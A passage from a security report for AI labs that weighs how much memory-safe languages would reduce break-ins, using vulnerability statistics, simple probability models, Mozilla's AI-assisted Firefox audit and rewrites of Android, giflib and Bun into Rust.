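Writers often omit this qualification. IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025), an American think tank's proposal to translate open-source libraries into Rust, correctly ties the figure to C and C++ code in its main text. But a footnote cites an estimate that memory errors in such code cause about 70 per cent of all critical CVEs, which is a much bigger claim. Dan Wallach, who runs a programme on the same problem at DARPA, the US military's research agency, is more careful. His *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* limits the figure to critical systems such as Chrome and Windows.

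### The share in wider counts

The broadest count covers the whole CVE list. It comes from MITRE, an American nonprofit that maintains a catalogue of the underlying mistakes, called CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration), and ranks the 25 most dangerous each year. In the latest edition, *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), seven of the 25 entries are memory errors, if one includes a kind that usually only crashes the program. The highest-ranked memory error, writing outside the bounds of a buffer, is fifth, behind three common web application flaws and missing permission checks.

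Seven of 25 is the share of flaw types, and some types are far more common than others. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), which covers 39,080 CVEs published in the year to June 2025, allows a rough estimate of the share of individual flaws. Use after free and two kinds of buffer overflow together account for 2,022 classifications, equal to about 5 per cent of those CVEs, so the share for all memory errors is unlikely to be lower.

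The ranking also suggests an upper limit on the share of CVEs that are memory errors. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) explains that the score multiplies how often a weakness occurs by its average severity. Cross-site request forgery, a web flaw with 1,750 classifications, ranks third, above all seven memory errors. The four memory errors without counts can't have many more than 1,750 each unless they are much less severe on average. Adding four times 1,750 to the 2,022 classifications for the other three gives about 9,000, or 23 per cent of all CVEs. A few rarer memory errors fall outside the list, so this method can only place the share somewhere between 5 and 25 per cent.

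Most CVEs are never known to have been used in an attack. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has listed those that have in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue since 2021. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* analyses 182 entries from the catalogue, drawn from the same year as the Top 25. The Top 25 weaknesses account for 123 classifications among these entries, and 39 of the 123, or 32 per cent, are memory errors. The other entries have different weaknesses or no usable classification. If none of them is a memory error, the share falls to 21 per cent.

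The most common weakness in the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities is command injection, with 20 cases. The vulnerable program passes an attacker's text to the operating system, which runs it as a command. This can also happen in a program written in Rust.

Google's threat intelligence group reviews zero-days every year. Its review for 2025, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), counted 90 vulnerabilities that attackers exploited before a patch was public. Roughly 35 per cent were memory errors, although zero-days might seem the most likely place to find such errors, because the attackers who exploit zero-days tend to be the most skilled.

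| What was counted | Period | Total | Memory errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVEs in Microsoft's products | About 12 years to early 2019 | Every CVE Microsoft fixed | About 70% |
| High and critical flaws in Chrome's stable version | 2015 to 2020 | 912 flaws | About 70% |
| Vulnerabilities on Google's servers | Published in 2024 | All services, in every language | 16–29% |
| All CVEs | June 2024 to June 2025 | 39,080 CVEs | Roughly 5–25% (estimate) |
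| Kinds of flaw in the CWE Top 25 | June 2024 to June 2025 | 25 kinds | 7 kinds (28%) |
| US catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities | June 2024 to June 2025 | 123 classifications, among 182 entries | 39 (32%) |
| Zero-days used in attacks | 2025 | 90 flaws | About 35% |

Memory errors used to account for a larger share of zero-days. Rebert and Kern cite 68 per cent from an earlier count by Project Zero, Google's team of bug hunters. Different teams made the two counts, so some of the gap may come from their methods, but the targets have also changed. Browsers, which are mostly C++, made up less than 10 per cent of the 2025 zero-days, a marked drop from 2021 and 2022. Business software and appliances rose to a record 48 per cent. Charrier and colleagues think browser makers' defences are working, but also that attackers have become better at hiding.

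Memory errors remain one of the main ways attackers break into browsers and operating system kernels. Every browser sandbox escape that the Google team examined in 2025 went through the operating system or hardware-related software beneath the browser, and two used flaws in the software for phone graphics chips. Training clusters also rely on kernels and graphics drivers, though different ones.

### How intruders first get in

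The American telecoms company Verizon publishes a large yearly study of data breaches. The 2026 edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025 (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026). Verizon reports that 31 per cent of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability (*Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds*, 2026), up from 20 per cent in the previous edition (Infosecurity Magazine, *Verizon DBIR*). Stolen credentials had been the most common starting point in every earlier edition but fell to 13 per cent (Underhill, *2026 Verizon DBIR*, 2026).

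Mandiant, the security company that Google owns, counts only attacks it has investigated itself. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts exploits at 32 per cent for 2025, and they have led Mandiant's list for six years running. SecurityWeek gives the shares for the other main routes:

- phishing by voice, in which the attacker talks to the victim, usually by phone: 11 per cent
- prior compromise, in which an earlier intrusion provides the way in: 10 per cent
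- stolen credentials: 9 per cent
- phishing by email: 6 per cent

These shares cover only the investigations in which Mandiant could identify how the intruder got in, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. They therefore exclude break-ins where the intruder left no trace of the first step.

Suppliers are hard to list as a separate route because they can be involved in any of the others. For example, a break-in through a flaw in a purchased firewall counts as an exploited vulnerability, and one that uses a contractor's stolen login counts as a stolen credential.

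RAND's experts thought in 2024 that low-skilled attackers had a better chance of breaking into a single target with trickery than with code flaws. Exploits can still cause more break-ins overall, even if they fail against most targets, because attackers can try a working exploit for a popular product on thousands of organisations with little effort.

If exploits start about 31 per cent of break-ins, and memory errors are 21 to 35 per cent of exploited flaws, then memory errors start roughly 7 to 11 per cent of break-ins. This estimate assumes that every exploited flaw leads to the same number of break-ins, though one flaw may let attackers into a single company and another into hundreds. It also leaves out flaws used after the initial break-in. Attackers often use a kernel flaw to take full control of a machine they have already entered, and kernel flaws are frequently memory errors.

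The first step often goes through an edge device, meaning a router, firewall or remote-access gateway that sits between a company's network and the internet. Just over half of the zero-days that Charrier and colleagues attributed to state espionage groups were in edge devices and security appliances. The typical flaws there are simple ones:

- The device fails to check its input, so an attacker can inject commands or database queries.
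- The device checks a user's identity or permissions incompletely, so an attacker can get past the login or reach administrative functions.
- The device rebuilds stored objects from data an attacker has supplied, and runs the attacker's code in the process.
- The device works as designed, but the design is insecure.

These devices also have memory errors, but command injection and unsafe deserialization often let an attacker run code reliably without the difficult work of exploiting one. If a lab rewrote its own servers in Rust but left such an appliance at the edge of its network, it would still have one of the entry points that state groups use most.

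### Biases in the counts

Every catalogue depends on what people look for and choose to report. Automated testing tools are good at detecting crashes and invalid memory accesses. A missing permission check causes neither, so heavy testing finds memory errors more readily than logic bugs. That probably raises the memory share in products like Chrome, which Google tests constantly. The full CVE list, by contrast, contains many web flaws. The number of CVEs classified as cross-site scripting, the top entry in MITRE's ranking, grew by more than 3,000 in a year.

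CVE counts also depend on reporting rules. The Linux kernel's developers now assign a CVE to nearly every bug they fix. According to the security company Zafran, this has added thousands of entries that would once have counted as routine maintenance. The kernel's share of CVEs is therefore a poor measure of how often attackers use kernel flaws.

Classification is also patchy. In the latest data, 67 per cent of CVEs came with a weakness type from the organisation that published them, up from 53 per cent a year earlier. MITRE also stopped merging specific weaknesses into broader ones in 2025, so three kinds of buffer overflow newly appeared in the Top 25. This is partly why the list shows more memory errors than the previous one.

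Severity scores are a separate problem because they measure how much damage a flaw could do and are a poor guide to whether anyone will use it. Cross-site request forgery and missing authorisation checks rank third and fourth in the Top 25, yet neither has a case in the exploited catalogue for that year. Command injection ranks ninth in the Top 25 but first among exploited flaws. MITRE cautions that some attacks are harder to detect than others, so flaws with no recorded cases may still have been exploited.

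Many flaws have no official severity score either. Sonatype, a company that sells tools for managing open-source software, examined 1,552 open-source vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025 and found that 64 per cent lacked a score from the US national database. Its reviewers rated nearly half of the unscored ones high or critical.

Catalogues of attacks under-report the operations that frontier labs fear most. Mandiant found that cyber espionage went unnoticed for a median of 122 days, against 14 days for all intrusions. Most edge devices can't run the monitoring software that would reveal an intruder, and Charrier and colleagues believe their count of 14 edge-device zero-days is too low. They suspect they are missing browser attacks as well. The missing edge-device attacks mostly exploit injection and permission flaws, while the missing browser attacks mostly exploit memory errors, so nobody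 can tell whether the published share of memory errors is too high or too low.

Spies may also be stockpiling flaws that no catalogue will list for years. In 2025 a group that Google links to China stole intellectual property, possibly including source code, from technology companies. Source code would help the group look for new vulnerabilities in those companies' products.

All the attack figures predate the AI models that are best at finding bugs. Verizon's data end in October 2025, six months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, Verizon's researchers mostly blame the rise in exploitation on slower patching, with companies taking almost two weeks longer on average to fix a flaw than the year before. In *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's investigators likewise do not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

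The mix may look quite different in the 2026 data. More memory errors will probably reach the CVE list, because a tool can confirm them automatically, which gives anyone running an AI search the same reason as Carlini and colleagues to start with them. It is harder to predict how often attackers will exploit them. Injection flaws have been popular partly because they are easy to exploit, while exploiting memory errors took rare skill. A model that writes a kernel exploit for about $2,000 removes much of that difference, but defenders can use the same searches to fix memory errors first. Memory errors' share of exploited vulnerabilities could therefore rise or fall from the recent figure of about a third, which comes from a period when skilled human labour was still the main constraint.

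### Which share should guide a lab?

The share varies within a lab, depending mostly on the language a program is written in and where it sits in the network. For the Linux kernel, GPU drivers and other large C and C++ codebases, a reasonable starting assumption is that 70 per cent of serious flaws are memory errors. That figure comes from similar code, though the counts are now old. Android's share was once about the same but has fallen as its developers wrote more new code in memory-safe languages.

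For the lab's software as a whole, about a third is a better guide, since that figure comes from flaws that attackers exploited across many products. Google's 16 to 29 per cent is a useful check because it describes a large company's servers, which run code in a mixture of languages, though it counts flaws found rather than flaws exploited. At the edge of the network, injection and permission flaws are likely to cause a lab more trouble than memory errors. The estimate that 7 to 11 per cent of break-ins come from memory errors is too uncertain to plan around, but it is a good reason to doubt claims that Rust would prevent 70 per cent of break-ins.

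A lab can get a more relevant number from its own records. It knows which programs an outsider can reach and which ones stand between those programs and the model weights. It could sort the past few years' serious flaws in that software by type and count more heavily the ones attackers are known to have used. This would show where memory errors are concentrated. The lab would need to repeat the exercise often, since people are now using AI to find flaws faster than maintainers can fix them.

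## How much does removing some vulnerabilities lower the chance of a break-in?

A lab can remove most of the flaws in a program and still be almost as easy to break into. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, so the lab is safe only if the attacker misses every remaining flaw. How much each removal helps therefore depends on how good the attacker is at finding flaws.

### The arithmetic for one program

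Suppose a program contains N usable flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in, and the attacker finds and exploits each with probability p. If success with one flaw has no bearing on success with another, the attacker misses all of them with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured N or p for a real cluster. If N is 100 and p is 1 per cent, the attacker has a 63 per cent chance of getting in. Suppose the lab then rewrites the program in a memory-safe language and eliminates 70 flaws, in line with the share of flaws that are memory errors in large C and C++ programs. With 30 flaws left, the chance falls to 26 per cent.

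If a better attacker, perhaps one using AI, has a 10 per cent chance of finding each flaw, the same rewrite lowers the chance of a break-in from almost 100 per cent to 96 per cent. The lab would have to get down to about five flaws to lower it to 41 per cent.

If a system has N flaws and an attacker has probability p of finding each one, the attacker finds N × p flaws on average. When that average is well below one, removing half the flaws nearly halves the chance of a break-in. When it is ten, removing half makes almost no difference, because the attacker still finds about five and needs only one.

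Some flaws are easier to find than others, although the formula assumes they are all equally easy. Suppose ten of the 100 flaws are easy, with a 30 per cent chance of discovery each, and the other 90 are hard, with a 0.1 per cent chance each. The attacker then gets in 97 per cent of the time. Removing 70 of the hard flaws leaves that figure at 97 per cent, while removing the ten easy ones lowers it to 9 per cent.

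The formula also keeps p fixed when the lab removes flaws. But if the lab removes them by deleting code, the attacker can put the same effort into searching what remains. Suppose deleting 70 per cent of the code removes 70 of 100 flaws, and the attacker searches the rest about three times as thoroughly, raising p from 1 to 3.3 per cent. The chance of a break-in is still 63 per cent. A rewrite that leaves the program the same size doesn't let the attacker search more thoroughly with the same effort. Deleting code works better against an attacker who could already search everything thoroughly, because that attacker gains little from having less to search.

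A lab doesn't know the value of p. If it considers 1 per cent and 10 per cent equally likely, it should put the risk from 30 flaws at 61 per cent, the average of the two results.

### Two layers

If an attacker must break through two layers, and breaking one doesn't help with the other, the chance of breaking both is the chance of breaking the first multiplied by the chance of breaking the second. Both layers fail about 7 per cent of the time if each fails 26 per cent of the time, and about 92 per cent of the time if each fails 96 per cent of the time.

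| Usable flaws per layer | Chance of finding each | One layer fails | Both of two independent layers fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 63% | 40% |
| 30 | 1% | 26% | 7% |
| 100 | 10% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 30 | 10% | 96% | 92% |
| 5 | 10% | 41% | 17% |

Extra layers multiply the benefit of removing flaws, but only once each layer is fairly strong. An attacker with a 96 per cent chance of getting through each layer would still get through all eight layers that RAND requires at SL5 about 71 per cent of the time.

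If two layers share code, the chance that both fail is higher than the product of their separate chances. Suppose two containers each depend on code with 30 flaws, at a p of 1 per cent, and ten of the 30 are in a kernel they share. Each container still fails 26 per cent of the time, but both fail 13 per cent of the time instead of 7 per cent, because a single kernel flaw opens both. Even if the lab removed every flaw outside the kernel, the figure would drop only to about 10 per cent, which is still higher than the 7 per cent for two flawed layers that share no code.

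The kernel probably also has a high p. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber model reproduced 1,724 Linux kernel vulnerabilities and wrote 948 working exploits that raise a user's privileges, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

A library that two layers share causes the same problem, even if each program has its own copy. *The Attack of the Clones* examined 80 vulnerabilities in code shared by two applications. The patches for the two applications came out a median of 11 days apart, and up to 118 days apart. During that gap, an attacker could study the first patch and exploit the flaw in the other application.

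### Do flaws run out?

Whether a lab can get from 100 flaws to five depends on how common vulnerabilities are. Schneier (2014) described two possibilities in *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?* If vulnerabilities are sparse, each fix removes a meaningful share of what attackers could use. If they are plentiful, attackers and defenders will mostly find different ones, so fixing some will hardly slow an attacker down. Schneier thought they were plentiful but unevenly distributed, so that tools and coding practices that eliminate whole classes of easy flaws still help greatly.

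The security researcher Dan Geer thought vulnerabilities were scarce enough for the US government to buy all those on the market and have them fixed. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues instead that any modern software in use always has more vulnerabilities to find.

Errata Security's *Vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016) takes a position between these views. It argues that researchers can make flaws rare in a heavily studied program such as Chrome or OpenSSL, but that changes to the world's enormous body of code add flaws faster than anyone removes them. This gives a lab a reason to run fewer programs and study them intensively.

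Comparing the flaws that two teams find gives an estimate of how many are left. If each team finds 100 flaws in a program and 50 are on both lists, the program probably had about 200 in total. If only five are on both lists, it probably had about 2,000. The method assumes that the teams search independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find, so it underestimates the total when both teams find the easy ones.

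The best-known data on such overlaps come from RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, in which Ablon and Bogart studied more than 200 zero-days that exploit developers had kept private between 2002 and 2016. Outsiders found about 5.7 per cent of a typical stockpile within a year. The flaws had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years, and the median time to write an exploit was 22 days, according to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017). Geer and Callas (2017), in *To Burn or Not to Burn*, quote RAND's conclusion that a serious attacker can always get an affordable zero-day for almost any target.

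Such a small overlap suggests that there were many more flaws than people could find at the time. The sample may understate the overlap, because exploit developers have good reason to keep flaws they expect nobody else to find. Rediscovery can also come in bursts. Schneier points out that Heartbleed went unnoticed for two years before two researchers independently found it within two days of each other.

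AI is probably increasing the overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find, since many people now search with similar models. Mozilla reports a rise in duplicate security reports about Firefox, some from outsiders who found a bug before its own tools did, and now reserves the first seven days for those tools. More overlap would help defenders, because the flaws they fix would more often be ones that attackers had already stockpiled or were about to find.

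Software flaws used to go unrepaired for years. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) found that flaws in 11 open-source projects lasted an average of four years between introduction and repair, ranging from about two in Chromium to about seven in OpenSSL. It also found that fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it crashes, had not significantly reduced how long memory errors lasted. codeblog (2016) found an average of roughly five years for Linux kernel flaws, about the same as in a 2010 analysis.

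A program's supply of vulnerabilities can be finite even if many of them go unnoticed for years. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues examined 22 years of OpenBSD vulnerabilities and nine years of Firefox ones, and concluded that both programs had become more secure. But their data end in 2020, and in 2026 AI models found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD and hundreds of flaws in Firefox. The number of reported flaws can fall because few are left, or because the people searching have found most of the ones they are able to find.

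### What happened when Mozilla searched Firefox with AI

Firefox is one of the best public tests of whether AI can find all the flaws in a large program. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a file-by-file search much like Anthropic's own. The model had to build a test case that triggered the bug, which eliminated most false reports. Of the 271 bugs that Mythos Preview found for version 150, Mozilla rated 180 high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. AI searches also found bugs that were 15 and 20 years old. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

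The audit found 271 bugs, but N in the formula is smaller because not every bug is a separate way into a computer. Mozilla rates most bugs by how the program crashes and generally doesn't check whether an attacker could exploit them. An attacker usually also needs a second flaw to escape the sandbox around each website, so Firefox has at least two layers.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) argues that "the defects are finite" and that defenders will soon be able to find them all. Attackers used to benefit from bugs that automated tools missed but a skilled person could find with months of work. That advantage disappears once a machine can find everything a person can. Mozilla had not seen any AI-discovered bug that an elite researcher couldn't have found, and it doubts that future models will uncover entirely new kinds of bugs.

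Firefox's later releases don't yet show the supply of vulnerabilities running out. Version 159, released on 27 October, came with 167 security patches (Arghire, 2026, *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*). Of these flaws, 108 were of high severity (Security NEXT, 2026, *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開*). That is fewer than in version 150, but Mozilla had since halved the time between releases, so the number of fixes per month may hardly have changed.

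CVE counts can't settle how much removing some vulnerabilities lowers the chance of a break-in. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) explains that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory error it finds internally, whereas it used to group many under one CVE. The search tools have also changed. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously undisclosed Firefox flaws, so Mythos Preview's first sweep had clearly not found every flaw. The number of flaws that both models found would be a better guide to how many remain, but the 81 exclude those.

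Mozilla got a more lasting result from an earlier change to Firefox's design. Researchers had escaped the sandbox several times by tampering with prototypes, the templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Mozilla froze the prototypes by default instead of fixing each case separately. During the audit, the AI models tried this route many times and the frozen prototypes stopped them. A change like this removes a group of flaws, so it still works when p is high.

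### Searching before the attacker does

A defender with the same AI as the attacker has some advantages. A lab can search its code before deploying it, and it can fix a flaw without first writing an exploit. It may also get the best models earlier. *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Mozilla says early access let it find many deep flaws before attackers had comparable tools.

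An audit can fix most flaws and still leave a break-in likely. With 100 flaws and a p of 10 per cent, fixing 90 of them leaves a 65 per cent chance of a break-in. The true risk would be lower if the attacker's model tends to find the same flaws as the defender's, because it would then tend to miss the remaining ten. A better model might find them, so the lab would have to repeat the audit with each new model.

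Finding a flaw also does not make a machine any safer until the fix is running on it. In Chrome, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), someone has to find the bug, assess it, fix it and release an update, and then the user has to restart the browser. This work takes people away from other tasks. The Firefox team now spends 27 per cent of its engineering effort on security fixes, up from about 10 per cent a year earlier, according to 何 (2026), in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*.

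Publishing a fix can raise p for everyone who has not installed it. Antipov reports that Mozilla has seen signs that, once fixes are public, GLM 5.3, a less capable model, can exploit some of the flaws that stronger models found. *The Attack of the Clones* found that when exploits came out, at most 14 per cent of vulnerable machines had typically received the patch. Mozilla has moved to weekly updates and plans to release fixes for different layers at different times. An attacker who needs two flaws could then learn only one from a published fix and would have to find the other unaided. Staggering the fixes is an attempt to keep the layers independent, so that the two chances still multiply.

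New code adds flaws, no matter how well the lab searches the old code. According to codeblog, kernel developers were getting better at fixing bugs but were also adding more of them, and Shi and colleagues found that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code. Mozilla warns that AI-written software could become too complex for people to understand, and could get buggier at least as fast as bug-finding tools improve. Antipov says Mozilla's developers now check code changes for new defects, which should catch some before release.

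N can't stay below the level at which the lab removes as many flaws each month as the program gains. If a program gains ten usable flaws a month and the lab removes 20 per cent of the total each month, N settles at 50. Doubling the removal rate to 40 per cent lowers N to 25, which still gives an attacker with a p of 10 per cent a 93 per cent chance of breaking in. To reach five, the lab would also have to cut the number of new flaws from ten a month to two. Patching after release doesn't reduce that number, so the lab would have to catch flaws before release, add less code, or write code in a way that produces fewer flaws.

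## What have rewrites in memory-safe languages achieved?

Memory-safe languages reduce the number of new flaws because the compiler rejects many memory errors before a program runs, and runtime checks stop most of the rest. The best large-scale evidence comes from Google's Android, where memory errors fell from 76 per cent of vulnerabilities in 2019 to under 20 per cent in 2025. Android's developers wrote new code in safer languages and left most of the old code alone. Rewriting old code has a much shorter track record, and one prominent rewrite, of Ubuntu's basic command-line tools, introduced dozens of new vulnerabilities. AI systems have recently made rewriting fast and cheap.

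### How the languages prevent memory errors

C programmers must allocate each block of memory and free it after use. The language doesn't stop them from freeing a block too early, freeing it twice or reading past its end. Zig, a newer language, also leaves this work to the programmer. The Bun team wrote its popular tool for running JavaScript in Zig. Bun (2026) lists bugs the team fixed in one release, including several cases of using memory after freeing it, one case of freeing memory twice, and reads and writes outside a buffer. The team had been running its tests with a memory error detector on every change and fuzzing the program around the clock.

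In Rust, every piece of data has one owner, usually a variable. When the owner goes out of scope, the program frees the memory automatically, and only once. Other parts of the program can borrow the data through references, under two rules that the compiler enforces. A reference can't outlast the data it points to, which prevents use after free. While one part of the program holds a reference that can change the data, no other part can use that data, so code can't move or resize something that other code is still reading.

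```rust
let packet = vec![10, 20, 30];
let first = &packet[0];   // borrow the first number
drop(packet);             // free the memory
println!("{first}");      // use the borrowed number
```

The compiler rejects this program because `first` would point to memory that the third line had freed. An equivalent C program would normally compile and then read whatever that memory contained.

The compiler often can't know which element a program will read, since the position may arrive over the network. Rust therefore checks positions while the program runs. *The AI bugpocalypse is here. Now what?* (Cable, 2026) uses a similar three-byte packet to show what happens when a program tries to read a fourth byte. One way of reading it returns "None", and the programmer has to decide how to handle the missing byte. With square brackets, the program stops. A stopped server is a nuisance, but unlike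 servers with the Heartbleed flaw, it doesn't send out neighbouring memory.

Go, Java and Kotlin also check that array accesses are in bounds, but they prevent use after free with a garbage collector, which frees memory for the programmer once the program can no longer reach it. The collector needs extra memory and processor time, which is a problem for kernels, drivers and firmware. Rust does most of its checking before the program runs, so it is the usual replacement for C there.

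These guarantees don't extend to unsafe code, which even Rust's standard library contains. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) reports several memory errors in that code.

### Android's change of language

Around 2019, Google began to move new Android development to memory-safe languages, at first mainly Java and Kotlin. Android 12 added support for Rust. Android 13 was the first version in which most new code was memory-safe, according to Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022). About 21 per cent of its new native code, which would otherwise be in C or C++, was in Rust. Google said it aimed to write new code in memory-safe languages rather than convert existing C and C++.

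| Year | Memory errors reported | Share of Android's vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 35% |
| 2024 | 36 (projected from 27 by September) | 24% |
| 2025 | – | Below 20% |

The first two shares come from LWN's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13 (Google security blog)*, the 2024 figures from Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024), and the latest share from Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025). The early counts cover high- and critical-severity flaws in Android's security bulletins.

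Part of the fall in memory errors' share of Android vulnerabilities came from a rise in other flaws. Dividing the yearly counts of memory errors by their shares suggests that other flaws rose from about 70 a year in 2019 to about 158 in 2022. Android's bulletins kept listing about 20 vulnerabilities a month over that period, so someone who only counted vulnerabilities would have seen little progress.

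Google replied that the remaining flaws were less dangerous. In 2022 memory errors made up 36 per cent of the vulnerabilities in the bulletins, but 86 per cent of the critical ones and 89 per cent of those that an attacker could exploit remotely. Over the preceding few years, memory errors had accounted for 78 per cent of the Android flaws that attackers were known to have exploited. A missing permission check usually exposes one kind of information, while a memory error can let an attacker run code inside a process and get everything that process can reach. For a lab, the worst place for a memory error is an inference server, which has the weights in memory.

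This is a before-and-after comparison, and Google warned that correlation doesn't mean causation. In the same years, it also gave Android a hardened memory allocator, added error detectors to phones in use and expanded its fuzzing. Google doubts that these measures explain the shift, because other projects adopted the same technologies without a major change in their mix of vulnerabilities. But it doesn't name those projects or show that they are similar to Android in size or type. The change of language is still probably the main cause, because the compiler rejects the kind of error that became rarer.

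By late 2025, Android had about five million lines of Rust. Its developers had found one potential memory vulnerability in that code, or 0.2 per million lines, and fixed it before release. Vander Stoep puts the historical figure for Android's C and C++ at about 1,000 per million lines, and describes the difference as more than a thousandfold.

A rate based on one flaw is very uncertain, but luck can't explain a gap this large. If the true rate were 1.1 flaws per million lines, developers would have expected to find five or six, and would have had only about a 2.5 per cent chance of finding one or none. Even that rate is 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++. A more serious problem is that people have had many more years to search the C and C++ code. The Rust code may also contain undiscovered flaws, particularly in the 4 per cent or so that is unsafe, but there would have to be thousands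 of them to close the gap.

Vander Stoep's comparison of individual code changes comes closer to a controlled test. It matches Rust and C++ changes by size and includes only changes by Android platform developers, many of whom write both languages. The Rust changes needed about 20 per cent fewer revisions and spent 25 per cent less time in review. Developers withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. But nobody assigned the languages at random, so the Rust tasks may have been easier. These results also measure general quality, and developers can withdraw a change for reasons unrelated to security.

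### Whether old code is worth rewriting

Google had a mathematical reason for leaving old code alone. Suppose vulnerabilities last λ years on average before someone finds and fixes them, and each is equally likely to go at any moment. The share that remains after t years is then:

e^(−t/λ)

In Android and Chromium, the average lifetime of a vulnerability (λ) is about 2.5 years, so only about 14 per cent of the original vulnerabilities remain after five years. This implies that five-year-old code has 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. Alexopoulos and colleagues found longer lifetimes in other open-source projects, which imply 3.4 times fewer. Google also simulated a codebase that doubles every six years and takes ten years to switch to safe languages for new code. In the simulation, the number of memory vulnerabilities fell sharply even while memory-unsafe code was still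 growing.

This argument is weaker against automated attackers. The lifetimes come from vulnerabilities that people eventually found with the tools they had at the time, so the formula describes how quickly people used to remove flaws. AI systems have since found decades-old flaws in OpenBSD and Firefox, which shows that some old code was less safe than its record suggested. To estimate what a better attacker could still find, a lab needs other evidence, such as the results of a new search for flaws.

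Google replaces old code where the risk is high, usually in parsers, the parts of a program that interpret incoming data. Chromium now has Rust parsers for PNG images, web fonts and JSON data. Google's *Bringing Rust to the Pixel Baseband* describes a Rust parser for internet name lookups in the modem firmware of the Pixel 10 phone. Parsers are good candidates because they are small compared with the programs around them and attackers can often choose the data that parsers read.

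### Google's translation of giflib

Giflib is a C library of about 3,000 lines that reads and writes GIF images. In *Scaling Memory Safety*, Google presents a project in which it used its Gemini model to translate the library into Rust. *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞* (何, 2026) gives the fullest account of the method. The engineers Bastian Kersting and Max Hils gave Gemini the C code and asked for equivalent Rust. They kept the original names of the library's functions and data so that existing C programs could use the new version without changes.

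People had to correct how the first translation handled pointer ownership and lifetimes. C code doesn't record which part of a program must free a block of memory, but a Rust version must specify this correctly. The hardest corrections were where C programs call the library. Rust's compiler can't check how a C program uses memory, so mistakes there can still cause memory errors.

Google then used differential testing, in which both versions decoded more than 30 million real GIF files and engineers checked that the images matched bit for bit. Gemini helped fix the differences. Real files are mostly well formed, so the engineers also fuzzed both versions for six days, with 200 million test runs.

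The fuzzing found two flaws in the original C code. The decompression code handled an unusual case badly, and an earlier patch had introduced a write outside a buffer. An outside researcher later reported the second flaw, but Google had already switched its production systems to the Rust version, which didn't have it. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-26740*, the flaw lets a remote attacker crash programs that use the library, and three Debian releases are vulnerable.

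Google's Rust image decoder ran about as fast as the C version. After the switch, Google removed the sandbox it had used for image decoding, which shortened the slowest responses. In Chromium, a Rust program that generates QR codes became 20 times faster when its developers removed its sandbox. A lab should be much more reluctant to remove a sandbox for speed, because doing so would undo some of the protection that the rewrite added. A sandbox still limits the damage if the boundary code has a memory error, and RAND's higher security levels depend on having several independent layers.

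Differential testing is a controlled comparison because the inputs are identical and only the implementation changes. However, it tests only whether the versions behave alike, so it won't reveal a logic bug that a faithful translation copies from the C version. The evidence for better security is one avoided flaw and what Rust's rules are known to prevent. Tests also cover only the cases they reach, and *RustAssure* (2025) notes that unit tests leave significant parts of large, complex applications unchecked. Proof can fill that gap for a small parser. Runtime Verification, a company that checks software mathematically, fuzzed a Rust version of a Linux parser against the original, then used the proof checker Lean to prove that the Rust was safe for every possible input.

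InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) concludes that AI translations need continuing human oversight. A person can read all of a 3,000-line translation, but AI systems have since translated programs more than a hundred times as long.

### Large programs in days

The largest of these is Bun's. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust. Anthropic therefore has an interest in how the project looks. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, describes the steps:

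- Sumner and Claude spent about three hours working out how patterns in the Zig code should look in Rust. Claude wrote the results into a 600-line guide.
- Claude translated three of the 1,448 files as a trial, and separate sessions of Claude criticised the result.
- Sixty-four copies of the model translated the rest in about two days, with two reviews of each change.
- The complete translation produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents fixed in about 12 hours.
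- The agents spent most of the remaining time getting the program to pass its existing tests.

The project took 11 days and would have cost $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. Gergely adds that the method depends on having such an engineer, and on tests thorough enough that passing them means the program works.

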